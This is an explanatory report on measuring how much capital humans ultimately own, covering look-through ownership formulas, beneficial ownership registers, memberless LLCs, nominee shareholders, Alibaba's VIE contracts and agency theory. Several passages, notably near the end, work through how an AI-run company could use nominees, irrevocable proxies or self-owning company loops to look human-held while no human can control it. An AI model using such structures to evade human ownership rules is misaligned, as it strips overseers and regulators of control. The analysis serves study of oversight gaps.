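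The human-held share for the whole economy is the average of each company's human-held share, weighted by the assets the company owns apart from its stakes in other companies. If X has 300 of such assets and Y has 100, the result is (0.9 × 300 + 0.75 × 100) / 400, or about 86%. Weighting by market value would count some assets more than once. If share prices reflected everything the companies owned, X would be worth 437.5 and Y 275, a total of 712.5 for only 400 of assets, because each company's value includes part of the other's.

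The formula fails when a group of companies owns itself completely. If X owns all of Y and Y owns all of X, the equations reduce to $x = y$, and the matrix $I - A$ has no inverse. Any human-held share from 0% to 100% then satisfies the equations, as long as it is the same for both companies. Adding up the holdings layer by layer gives zero, since no person appears at any layer. Zero seems the more sensible convention, but the equations do not require it.

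Suppose one woman buys 0.1% of X, while Y keeps the other 99.9% and X still owns all of Y. Now $x = 0.001 + 0.999y$ and $y = x$, so both companies count as 100% human-held. She is the only outside owner, so all the value ultimately belongs to her. But she has only 0.1% of the votes in X, and whoever runs Y casts the rest, unless company law removes the votes on such shares. The look-through share measures claims to value, which Hart and Moore distinguish from the right to control the asset. A group of AI-run companies that owned nearly all of one another could therefore count as entirely human-held even though no human could outvote their managers.

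### What an AI-held category would need

The formula can also handle several kinds of holder if a table $H$ replaces the list $h$. The table has a column for each kind, such as people, governments, charities and entities with no owner, and the result is $(I - A)^{-1}H$. In the example with the foundation, the row for X would show 90% for people and 10% for the foundation. Every row of the result should add up to 100%, so a shortfall means the data are missing an owner or contain a closed loop.

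Deciding which capital belongs in each column is harder. If "AI-held" meant that an AI system was the legal owner, the column would be empty under present law. If a country let AI systems own property, those systems would seem to meet the existing definition of an institutional unit, and statisticians could give them a sector of their own. Until then, a more useful category would be capital that no human ultimately owns. This would include the capital of many charitable foundations, but a hospital foundation with human trustees is hardly a sign that people are losing influence. Statisticians would therefore also need to record whether people can appoint and remove whoever runs each entity.

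Capital with unknown owners would need a separate column, and the human-held share would be reported as a range. Present methods mostly assign unexplained wealth to households, which hides cases where the owner may not be human. If nobody knew who was behind the 20% stake in Y, the human-held share would be between 90% and 100% for X and between 75% and 100% for Y. The range would narrow as investigators identified more owners. An increase in the unknown share would be a reason to look more closely, though it could just as well come from tax evasion as from AI.

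Companies without shareholders have no share price, so they would also need a different valuation. The obvious substitute is the book value of their assets, though this often leaves out the value of their software and reputation.

This requires data on individual companies and their owners, which national accounts don't contain. Some countries keep registers of the people who ultimately own or control each company, and the table could be no more accurate or complete than those records.

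## Can ownership registers find the human behind a company?

A beneficial ownership register is a government's list of the people who ultimately own or control each company, known as its beneficial owners. An ordinary list of shareholders may name only another company, or someone who holds the shares for somebody else. Governments set up beneficial ownership registers to catch money launderers, and identifying a suspect requires much less information than accounting for every share.

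### Who counts as a beneficial owner

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, issued the first international standard on beneficial ownership in 2003 and tightened it in 2022. Countries must now combine several sources of ownership information and verify what they collect. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) reports that, in assessments made before the 2022 change, only 9% of countries met its test of effectiveness in this area, the lowest figure for any of its goals. Fewer than half had rules that largely complied even on paper.

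The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, defines a beneficial owner of a company as a person who holds at least 25% of its shares, votes or other ownership interests, or who controls it by other means. Those means include the right to appoint or remove most of the board and the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. Family ties and private agreements can count too. Companies have to look for both ownership and control, even after finding someone with a large stake.

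The 25% threshold leaves large gaps. If four people own a company equally, all four are beneficial owners, but if five do, none of them is unless one has control in some other way. A register can also name a person with 30% of a company and contain nothing about the other 70%. Open Ownership, which promotes these registers, warns in *FATF recommendation 24* that a 25% threshold can leave many relevant owners undisclosed. The European Commission may set a lower threshold for riskier types of company, normally 15% or less, but registers would still fall well short of the complete list of stakes needed to calculate look-through shares.

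Countries also differ in how they treat indirect stakes. Suppose a man owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 70% of a bakery. Under Germany's current rule, he is a beneficial owner of the bakery only if he controls the holding company, and he doesn't. The new EU rule multiplies the two stakes, which gives him 28% and puts him on the register. Legal 500's *Changes To The Transparency Register In Germany Effective July 2027* (2026) predicts that the change will add significantly more people. The number of owners on the German register would therefore jump in 2027, even if nobody bought or sold a share.

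In all these systems, a beneficial owner must be a natural person. The EU regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions within the company. An AI system that ran a company might fit that description well, but it could not be registered as the owner, so the search would continue until it identified a human or there was nowhere left to look.

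### Access to the European registers

The EU opened its registers to the general public in 2018. In November 2022 its Court of Justice ruled that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The 2024 reforms kept the registers but limited access to people with a "legitimate interest", a condition the EU had dropped in 2018. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) still judges the reforms an improvement overall, because they strengthen reporting and verification duties and link national registers more effectively.

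Access rules that were due by July 2026 let public authorities search the registers, along with banks and other firms that must check their customers. Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* lists academics, journalists and civil society organisations among those with a legitimate interest under the rules. An economist estimating the human-held share of capital could probably apply for access as an academic, but the interest has to concern the fight against money laundering.

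Access has been much harder in practice. Lamb writes in *UBO registers* that countries' rules varied after the 2022 judgment. Poland kept its register public, while France and Spain required a national identity document, which shut out foreign banks. Ireland had a procedure for people with a legitimate interest but, according to Lamb, had not processed a request since public access ended. Ireland has since replaced its test for legitimate interest with the EU's new one.

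The Court of Justice went further on 3 September 2026, in a case about a Latvian law that gave the public access to data on all shareholders, including small ones, of public limited companies. Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case* explains that the Court objected to giving everyone access to all the data, and suggests that restricted access would be easier to defend. Lists of small shareholders would fill many of the gaps that the 25% threshold leaves, but after the judgment researchers will probably have to request them country by country.

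### The United States and Britain

The United States nearly had the world's largest ownership register. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 the rules under it required about 32 million companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned them. After a series of court battles, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies in March 2025. According to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026), that left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rules.

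A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies that must still report don't have to name their American owners. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for millions of law-abiding small businesses and says FinCEN will delete the information Americans have already submitted. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners when they open an account, but FinCEN says it is legally required to revise that rule too. Banks' files are also private, so they can't replace a register that researchers could use to measure ownership across the economy.

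In Britain, by contrast, directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the company registry, since 18 November 2025. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that the registry had verified 12.18 million appointments by 11 November 2026, or 83% of those on the register, leaving about 2.5 million. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. The appointment figures count roles, as Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* points out, so a director of five companies counts five times.

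The penalties for ignoring the rules have so far been small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* describes a director who took part in board decisions and signed the accounts without verifying her identity. She verified it about nine months late, shortly before appearing in court, and was fined £166 plus costs.

An identity check shows that the person on the register exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they own or control the company. FATF's guidance treats these as separate things to verify, and the British figures cover only identity. They could rise to 100% even if some of the people named were acting on someone else's instructions. According to Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House*, the checks also don't yet cover companies that serve as directors of other companies, or the officers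 of companies listed as controllers. Chains of ownership would be hardest to follow in these cases.

### When the search finds nobody

When nobody can identify a company's owner, many countries have a fallback rule under which they usually still list a person. Tax Justice Network's *Drilling down to the real owners* (2020) traces this rule to FATF's 2012 standard, which sets out three tests to apply in order. The first is whether a person controls the company through ownership, and the second is whether a person controls it by other means. If neither test identifies anyone, the third is to name the "relevant natural person who holds the position of senior managing official". Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, calls this definition of an owner highly problematic.

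The EU's older rules have a similar fallback, and Germany has applied it by recording managers as "notional beneficial owners" without asking the company for a detailed justification. If five friends owned a brewery equally and none of them controlled it, the register would list the brewery's managing director. If nobody owned the brewery and an AI system ran it, the register would still list the managing director, even if she only signed what the system produced. Counting the human names in the register would therefore make both breweries look human-owned.

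The 2024 EU regulation corrects the definition. Its introductory text states that senior managers reported in this way "are not the beneficial owners". A company that finds no owner must declare that it has none or that it could not identify them, explain why, and give its senior managers' details. A directive adopted alongside the regulation (European Union, 2024) requires national registers to include both the declaration and the managers' details. The registers will still show a human name, but with a warning that this person isn't the owner.

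The regulation allows for companies and other bodies that have no owner. According to its introductory text, this could happen where an entity has no ownership interests or where nobody can ultimately control it. By October 2027, each member state must tell the Commission which of its legal forms have beneficial owners, and for which forms other than companies the fallback applies because of their structure. No other official source comes as close to listing where capital could be held without a human owner.

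These declarations would be a better basis for the measure than a count of names, but they would need sorting. A company may declare that it found no owner because its shares are widely spread, because an owner is hiding, or because there is none. The first case is not a problem for the human-held share, while the second should be counted as unknown ownership. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to read the explanations that companies file, and nobody can know how good those will be until the rules take effect.

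Britain records a company's owners and directors separately. A company that has no person with significant control files a statement saying so. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, so a company without a human owner would still have a human on file.

### Companies that nobody owns

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, describes how someone could create such a company under American law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners are called members.

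1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, which contains the company's internal rules.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company continues with no members.

The company is already a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, so the software can run it without becoming one. Other parties deal with an ordinary LLC whose decisions come from a program.

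The fourth step is the doubtful one, because a model statute that many states have drawn on dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern answers that an operating agreement can change this rule, since it isn't on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Where a state's law requires a member, he suggests founding two LLCs and making each the only member of the other before the founder leaves both. The two LLCs then form the closed loop for which the look-through formula has no unique answer.

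Company-law scholars disagree about whether this would work. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks companies controlled by algorithms are possible and dangerous, partly because punishment would do little to deter them. He doubts that governments would stop them, since states and countries compete for company registrations and a company formed in one place can usually do business in another. No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software.

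Bayern's company would have practical trouble even if the law allowed it. To open an American bank account, for example, it would currently have to name an individual with significant responsibility for managing it, though a founder could probably hire someone to fill that role. But the company would not have to report its owners to FinCEN, because no American company has had to since the rollback.

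Some older legal forms, such as foundations, already hold a lot of capital without having owners. The company that runs most IKEA shops belongs to a Dutch foundation, so tracing its shares upwards ends at a board and a stated purpose. The EU regulation treats a foundation's founders, board members and any beneficiaries as its beneficial owners. This makes sense for investigators, who can ask those people about the money. But a register used to measure the human-held share would show several humans behind capital that none of them owned.

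A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. In 2022 the family behind the clothing company Patagonia gave all of its voting shares to such a trust, which exists to protect the company's values. A purpose trust still needs a trustee, either a person or a legal entity, to hold the property. EU rules would count the trustees and the people who set up the trust among its beneficial owners. If the trustee were a company run by an AI system, someone would have to repeat the search for the human behind that company.

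A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages shared money through software on a blockchain, usually with votes attached to tokens that anyone can buy. Its participants may not know each other's names. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as LLCs since 2021, but many never register anywhere. American courts have been reluctant to accept that nobody is responsible for an unregistered DAO. In a 2024 case about Lido, a large DAO, a federal judge in California allowed claims to go ahead on the basis that it was a general partnership, which can make the partners personally liable for its debts. The alleged partners were investment firms, so finding a human would have meant tracing who owned them.

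### Can an AI system own anything today?

No country's law appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Neither law would clearly stop Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and software makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed the problem more directly by proposing to ban AI systems from owning property and serving as company officers.

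Some AI agents nevertheless have money that people think of as the agents' own. The best-known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey built and connected to a social media account. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Admirers later sent it crypto tokens that were, for a time, worth far more. Ayrey controlled the wallet, and he announced plans for a legal entity to look after the bot's assets. In law, the bitcoin belonged to Ayrey, even though he meant it for the bot. A complete register of assets would have correctly counted it as human-held, since Ayrey could have spent it.

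A later experiment is harder to classify. In October 2024, developers at Nous Research, an AI group, and Flashbots, a blockchain research company, gave an AI agent its own crypto wallet and social media account. They designed the system to keep the keys and passwords only inside a sealed part of a processor, where even the developers could not read them while the agent ran. The developers or one of their companies would presumably have legally owned anything in the wallet, but the design prevented them from spending it. Crypto wallets don't appear in company registers, so an agent that earned money this way would not affect the human-held share until somebody noticed the wallet and decided who owned it.

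## How do contracts separate legal ownership from control?

Shareholders can, by contract alone, sign away the right to vote, sell or collect profits from their shares while their names stay on the share register. Lawyers have long drafted such contracts for clients who wanted to keep their ownership secret or to control something the law did not let them own.

### Nominee shareholders

A nominee shareholder is a person or firm registered as the owner of shares who has agreed to act on someone else's instructions. Many nominees are harmless. Stockbrokers, for example, register clients' shares in their own names to make trades easier to settle.

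A private arrangement usually starts with a declaration of trust, in which the nominee states that she holds the shares for someone else. Simply-Docs' *Nominee Shareholders*, a guide from a British seller of legal templates, explains that a company does not record the trust on its share register, so it treats the nominee as the shareholder. She may also sign a share transfer form and leave the date blank, so that the real owner can complete it and take the shares whenever he likes. A power of attorney lets him act in her name in the meantime.

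Nominee directors sign similar papers. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes how one of its authors set up an English company with a nominee director. He received a power of attorney and her signed, undated letter of resignation, so he could dismiss her at any time, even retroactively.

Nominees can be very cheap. An employee of the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca served as a director of tens of thousands of companies for $6,000 a year. A recent immigrant to New Zealand earned $15 per signature and became the sole director of a company leasing a plane that turned out to be carrying weapons from North Korea. Nielson and Sharman's project sent more than 20,000 emails asking for shell companies or bank accounts. Of the providers willing to do business, 14% offered some kind of nominee service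 without being asked.

The rulebook of the United Arab Emirates' central bank describes a nominee as someone who is on record but has no power to direct the company. Nielson and Sharman are more cautious, because a nominee director has the same legal powers as any other director. The nominees who held money in Switzerland for Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, apparently took control of much of it after he died, against his family's wishes. A lawyer told one of the researchers that he had used his powers as a nominee to ignore an owner who was having a mental breakdown and giving harmful instructions. Undated resignation letters reduce this risk, but an owner who hides behind a nominee still gives up some control.

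### Thailand's 51% rule

Thailand's Foreign Business Act of 1999 bars foreigners from many lines of business unless they get permission. A company counts as Thai if foreigners hold less than half of it, so a foreigner who wants control can openly take 49% and find Thais to hold the other 51% for him.

Three Thai men owned, on paper, the majority of China Railway No. 10 (Thailand), a construction company. The Thaiger's Thai-language report *ด่วน! คุก 3 ปี ชวนหลิง จาง* (2026) lists their registered holdings as 40.8%, 10.2% and three shares, and the Chinese director Zhang Chuanling's as 49%. The company was helping to build an office tower in Bangkok that collapsed in an earthquake in March 2025, killing at least 92 people. Investigators then found that the Thai shareholders' jobs and incomes didn't match the value of their shares, and that the company had borrowed more than 2 billion baht from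 Chinese sources. The Nation's *Senate panel finds 3 suspected nominees of CREC No. 10 hold shares* (2025) reports that a Senate committee found the same three men among the shareholders of 11 other firms.

On 18 November 2026 a Bangkok court ruled that the three had held their shares on behalf of the company's overseas parent, which made the company legally foreign. The Thaiger's *Chinese director, Thai nominees jailed in SAO building collapse case* reports that Zhang was sentenced to three years in prison and two of the nominees, who were also directors, to almost five. The court ordered the nominees to give up their shares and the company to stop operating. Zhang and the company had denied the charges, and the verdict can be appealed.

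In March 2026 Thailand's Department of Business Development counted 118,016 legally Thai companies with some foreign shareholders, and estimated that more than 80% of them, or over 94,000, may involve nominees (The Nation, *DBD to tighten foreign business registration rules to curb nominee arrangements*, 2026). That estimate comes from the agency running the campaign against nominee companies, and courts have confirmed very few cases. Rattanarojmongkol (2026), in the newsletter *Weekly Insight #47*, reports that the department referred 62,467 entities to other agencies in the year to October, and sees a wide gap between finding suspects and punishing them. In October the prime minister ordered a further operation against 1,397 entities suspected of holding land through nominees (Thailand Business News, *Thai PM Orders Nationwide Crackdown on Illegal Nominee Land Holdings*, 2026).

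The department has had more visible success with new companies. Since January 2026, high-risk applicants have had to submit bank statements and other financial evidence. The Nation's *Nominee-risk firms fall 75% after tighter checks* (2026) reports that high-risk registrations fell from 3,511 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1,373 a year later. But some people avoided the checks by registering a company that didn't trigger them, then adding foreign shareholders or directors. Since August the checks have also covered such changes. The Nation's *Thailand sets business registration checks to curb nominees from Aug 1* (2026) explains that officials now want three months of bank statements from both the Thai investors and whoever receives their money.

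The department has also begun to suspect foreigners who became Thai citizens. According to Rattanarojmongkol, it screened 12,421 naturalised Thais and classed 1,932 of their companies as high risk. A rule based on shareholders' nationality does little to restrict these companies, because their owners are legally Thai no matter who gives them instructions.

### Alibaba's five contracts

Chinese internet companies face similar limits on foreign ownership, but they tell investors how they get around the limits. They use a variable interest entity (VIE), a company controlled through contracts by a party that does not hold a majority of its voting shares. The web portal Sina pioneered the structure for its New York listing in 2000, and many other Chinese companies have since used it.

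Alibaba's parent company, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, is registered in the Cayman Islands, so it counts as foreign in China (Alibaba 2026). Chinese citizens therefore own the companies that hold the restricted licences, known as variable interest entities (VIEs). The same four people, all from Alibaba's management or its partnership of senior staff, hold the VIEs for the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and for its cloud business through two partnerships and another company. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, Alibaba tells its investors that they "do not own any equity interests in the VIEs" (Alibaba 2026).

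A subsidiary that Alibaba does own signs five types of contract with each VIE or its owners.

| Contract | What the registered owners or the VIE agree to | What the subsidiary gains |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The owners borrow from the subsidiary to buy the VIE or fund its business | A debt it can hold over the owners |
| Share pledge | The owners put up all their shares as security for the loan and the other contracts | The right to have the shares sold if the owners break a contract, and first claim on the money |
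| Purchase option | Only the subsidiary may ask the VIE to reduce its capital or subscribe for new capital | A say over who can own the VIE |
| Voting proxy | Anyone the subsidiary names may use the owners' rights, and the owners can't withdraw this permission | The votes, including the power to appoint directors |
| Service agreement | The VIE buys services only from the subsidiary, for a fee the subsidiary proposes | Nearly all the profit |

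The proxy transfers the right to control the company, and the service agreement transfers the right to its profits. Hart and Moore distinguish between these two rights. The other three contracts make it harder for the registered owners to take either one back.

Alibaba's accounts show the effect of the service agreement. In the year to March 2026, its main VIEs took in 119.6 billion yuan from outside customers, about 12% of the group's revenue. They paid 21.5 billion yuan (about $3.1 billion) in service fees, which turned an operating profit of about 21.3 billion into a small operating loss. They still reported net income of 6.8 billion, mostly from outside their operations.

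Alibaba includes the VIEs' revenue, assets and debts in its own accounts, as if it owned them. American accounting rules require a company to consolidate another in this way if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the other company's results, and bears a significant part of the losses or receives a significant part of the benefits. Regulators introduced these rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had kept debts off its books by placing them in entities it didn't formally own, so a test based on majority shareholding would have missed them.

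Alibaba consolidates the VIEs in its accounts on the judgement that it controls them in practice, but this doesn't guarantee that a court would enforce the contracts. Alibaba says the contracts may not be as effective as direct ownership.

### How firm is control by contract?

The best-known loss of contractual control is Alibaba's loss of Alipay, its online payment business. In 2009 and 2010 Alibaba moved Alipay's shares to a Chinese company owned mostly by Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder and chief executive, but initially kept control of Alipay through contracts. In early 2011 Alibaba's management ended those contracts, arguing that Alipay needed to be free of foreign control to get a licence from China's central bank.

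The American internet company Yahoo and the Japanese investor SoftBank together owned roughly 70% of Alibaba. In May 2011, Yahoo disclosed that Alipay's shares had been moved out of Alibaba, and said that neither it nor SoftBank had known in advance. Alibaba said its board had discussed the transfer in 2009. A settlement that July entitled Alibaba to between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay later went public or was sold, but did not give Alibaba back control of Alipay. Alipay now belongs to Ant Group, and Alibaba describes its link to Alipay as a long-term contractual relationship.

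Alipay's share register did not change in early 2011, because Ma's company already held all the shares. Alibaba's management gave up Alibaba's rights under the contracts, so the registered owner didn't have to break them or win a court case. Ma led that management and was also the main owner of the company that benefited. Alibaba still lists conflicts of interest with the VIEs' owners and directors among the risks to its investors.

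Alibaba says no Chinese court has tested its VIE contracts, although the Supreme People's Court has ruled on related arrangements. In 2012 the court refused to uphold an agreement under which a Chinese company held shares in Minsheng Bank for Chinachem, a Hong Kong group, because the agreement used a lawful form to hide an unlawful purpose. In 2016 it upheld the sale of a school business to Ambow Education, which used a VIE, although the seller argued that the structure made the sale void. Neither judgment settles whether a company could enforce VIE contracts against the registered owners.

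China's legislators haven't settled whether control by contract counts as foreign investment. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law would have treated a company as foreign if foreigners actually controlled it, which would have covered many variable interest entities (VIEs). The law passed in 2019 doesn't mention control by contract, but its definition of foreign investment includes any other method specified by laws, regulations or the State Council. The government could therefore bring VIEs under the law without amending it. Security-review rules in force since January 2021 require approval for foreign investments that give the investor "actual control" in certain sectors, including internet services. The rules don't clearly define the term, and Alibaba thinks it could include control through contracts.

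In 2023 China's securities regulator began requiring companies to register their plans with it before listing abroad, and it has since let some companies with VIEs go ahead. The government could withdraw this tolerance. Alibaba warns that it might then have to give up its interests in the VIEs, and that its shares could become worthless.

Foreigners who own Thai businesses through nominees are in a weaker position, because the contract with the nominee is itself part of the offence. If the nominee refuses to cooperate, the owner can hardly ask a Thai court for help. He has to rely on the nominee's loyalty, fear or lack of interest in the business.

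### What a legal share misses

Alibaba holds 0% of the shares in companies that it controls almost completely. The registered owners hold all the shares but have signed away their votes and nearly all the operating profit. They have influence as Alibaba managers, but they would have that without the shares. Share records were also misleading for China Railway No. 10, where Thailand's register showed majority Thai ownership but the court found that the Thai shareholders were acting for a foreign parent company.

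So far, these contracts have distorted figures for foreign ownership more than they have distorted the human-held share. Alibaba's investors are people, or institutions that mostly hold money for people, so a variable interest entity (VIE) moves control from one group of humans to another. The human-held share would become misleading if the party that gained control were neither a person nor an institution acting for people.

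The look-through calculation wouldn't correct this, because it traces shares, and Alibaba has none in its VIEs. Researchers would need separate tables showing who can use the votes and who receives the profits. Thailand's financial regulator has started to consider who controls the securities and digital-asset firms it licenses. Mondaq's *Thailand Expands "Major Shareholder" Definition For Securities And Digital Asset Businesses* explains that, since early 2026, shareholders have counted as major if they can appoint or remove at least half the board or control most of the votes, whatever gives them that power. This test would cover someone with a small stake and proxies for everyone else's shares.

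In April the Thai SEC proposed going further by treating anyone who funds a major shareholder's purchase as a controlling person, with exceptions for ordinary bank loans. Mondaq's *Thai SEC Proposes Expanding Oversight To Cover Funding Sources* (2026) notes that the draft also covers guarantors and other indirect sources of money. It would probably cover a loan like the one in a VIE. But many lenders don't want to run the companies they finance, so the test would wrongly classify some of them as controlling persons.

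Consolidated accounts can also show who controls a company. If a company's results appear in the accounts of a group that owns none of its shares, contracts have probably given that group control. This check only works where the controlling party publishes accounts, which private companies often don't have to do.

### Could the same contracts put a human name on an AI-run company?

The known cases all have people on both sides, so any application to AI is an inference from how the contracts work. Suppose a country requires every warehouse company to have human shareholders, and a company run by an AI system lends a woman the money to buy all the shares in a warehouse company. In return, she signs a pledge, a purchase option and an irrevocable proxy, and the warehouse company agrees to pay its profit to the lender as service fees. The register would correctly show that a human owns all the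 shares, but she could not vote them, sell them freely or expect any profit.

Such contracts would be most useful where an owner might otherwise interfere, because an owner who would leave everything to the AI system anyway would not need to sign one.

The AI system couldn't sign the contracts, because it isn't a legal person. It would have to act through the second company. If that company had human owners who directed it, control would only have moved from one person to others. Removing humans completely would require a company without owners, such as Bayern's memberless LLC if a court accepted it, or a foreign entity outside the ownership rule.

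Two companies could also form a loop by contract, with the shareholders of each giving their votes to whomever the other company named. Both companies would be 100% human-held, even under the look-through formula, but no shareholder could vote in either. Courts might refuse to enforce this arrangement. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, allows a proxy to be irrevocable only if its holder also has an interest that the law recognises, such as a pledge of the shares. The loan and pledge in a VIE might meet that condition.

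Nominees also weaken the argument in *How to Count AIs* that the human owners of an AI agent's company, or A-corp, would not let its assets serve the AI's private goals. This seems plausible for owners who invest their own money and keep the profits, but nominees do neither. One provider in Vanuatu offered Nielson and Sharman's fictitious client a stand-in who would pose as the real owner, for about $2,800 plus 0.5% of the money passing through the bank account. Regulators enforcing a rule that required human owners would therefore have to check where the owners got the money for their shares and whether they had kept their votes. Thailand's bank-statement checks address the source of the money.

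The nominee's legal title would still give people a way to regain control. She might refuse to cooperate, as Marcos's nominees apparently did, and courts might refuse to enforce the contracts if they existed to evade the ownership rule. But she would have to want the warehouses, be able to run them or hire someone who could, and have the state's support. China has tolerated VIEs for more than 25 years, partly because they brought in foreign capital. A government that depended on AI-run companies for tax revenue and jobs might be just as reluctant to investigate who controlled them.

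## Why might owners with full rights decide little?

An owner who has kept the rights that nominees sign away, and can still vote, sell and dismiss managers, may also decide very little in her own company. Economists have studied this since the 1930s, mostly in companies that human managers run for human owners. Their main explanation is that decisions require knowledge, and owners often have good reason to avoid the effort of acquiring it.

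### Ownership without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the largest American companies no longer had dominant owners, and that other people mostly controlled them. Means (1931) had already set out the argument in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which divided what people loosely call ownership into interest, control and management. People with an interest in a company expect to benefit from it. People with control hold the main powers over it, which usually means the power to choose the board. Managers run it. Henry Ford and his family had all three at the Ford Motor Company, but different people can have each one.

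Owners with full voting rights may decide little when each holds only a small share, as at the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929, its largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and the 20 largest together had 2.7%. At the annual election, a shareholder could stay away, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy that gave the vote to a committee picked by the managers. So the managers could more or less choose their own successors, although they owned almost none of the stock. The closest parallel Gardiner Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

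In other companies, a few people had control far out of proportion to their stake. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million in a chain of holding companies and through it controlled eight major railways with assets of more than $2 billion. Berle and Means classed 44% of the 200 largest American companies as controlled by their managers. Means had earlier warned that any such classification involved a lot of error, because reliable information existed for only about two-thirds of the companies.

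Means also describes a fight that the managers lost. John D. Rockefeller Jr. asked the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana to resign, and the chairman refused. Rockefeller had only 14.5% of the votes, and the board supported the chairman, but Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders and won the next election of directors, in March 1929, with 59% of all the votes. Means doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have done it.

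Later researchers have questioned how common the separation was. Some found that most public companies in the United States have at least one large shareholder. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, review the evidence and conclude that American companies never went through a wholesale divorce of ownership and control, but that the idea is still a valid starting point. However common the separation was, the human-held share of capital does not measure it. That share would have been the same at Ford, where the owner ran the company, as at the Pennsylvania Railroad, where the owners had no part in running it.

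### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, treat the problem as a cost. In an agency relationship, as they define it, one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act for her and make some of the decisions. The agent won't always do what is best for the principal, and the resulting agency costs have three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line, through audits, budget limits or pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing his good behaviour. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would be best for her.

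Suppose a woman owns a hotel and employs a manager who likes expensive furniture. She spends 5 a year on audits, he spends 2 on a guarantee against his own misconduct, and she still loses 8 a year on furniture that guests don't notice. These agency costs total 15. If spending another 5 on audits would save only 3 on furniture, she is better off not doing it. A sensible owner therefore accepts some decisions she would have made differently.

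Companies with this problem have still thrived. Fama and Jensen (1983) suggest that one reason is that some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. For example, a hotel manager might propose a new wing, and a board would decide whether to build it. This protects the owners only if the board can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### Formal and real authority

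Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model what happens when the people who approve proposals know less than the people who make them. They distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. An owner with formal authority can always overrule her agent, but she will usually choose not to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are close enough.

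In the model, an owner and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some would be so bad that neither of them will pick one blindly. The owner puts effort into investigating and learns what every project is worth with probability $E$. The agent also investigates and succeeds with probability $e$. There are then three possibilities:

- If the owner is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth $B$ to her.
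- If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. She accepts it because the alternative is to do nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agent's aims match the owner's. If $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

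The table compares an ordinary agent with one who is better informed and better matched to the owner. The figures are invented for illustration, with $B = 1$.

| | Ordinary agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner is informed ($E$) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the agent is informed ($e$) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Value to the owner of the agent's choice ($\alpha$) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Choices the owner settles | 60% | 5% |
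| Choices the agent settles | 20% | about 90% |
| Owner's payoff before the cost of effort | 0.76 | about 0.91 |

The payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.76 with the ordinary agent and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91 with the better agent. The owner has 100% of the company in both cases, but she is better off with the better agent, even though she then settles only 5% of the choices.

She is better off because the agent has improved, though, not because she decides less. If she had the better agent and kept her own chance of being informed at 0.6, her payoff before effort would be higher still, at 0.96. But the better agent makes her effort less worthwhile. Becoming informed gains her $(1 - e\alpha)B$, the difference between the payoff from her own favourite project and what she can expect from leaving the choice to the agent. This is 0.6 with the ordinary agent and slightly less than 0.1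 with the better one.

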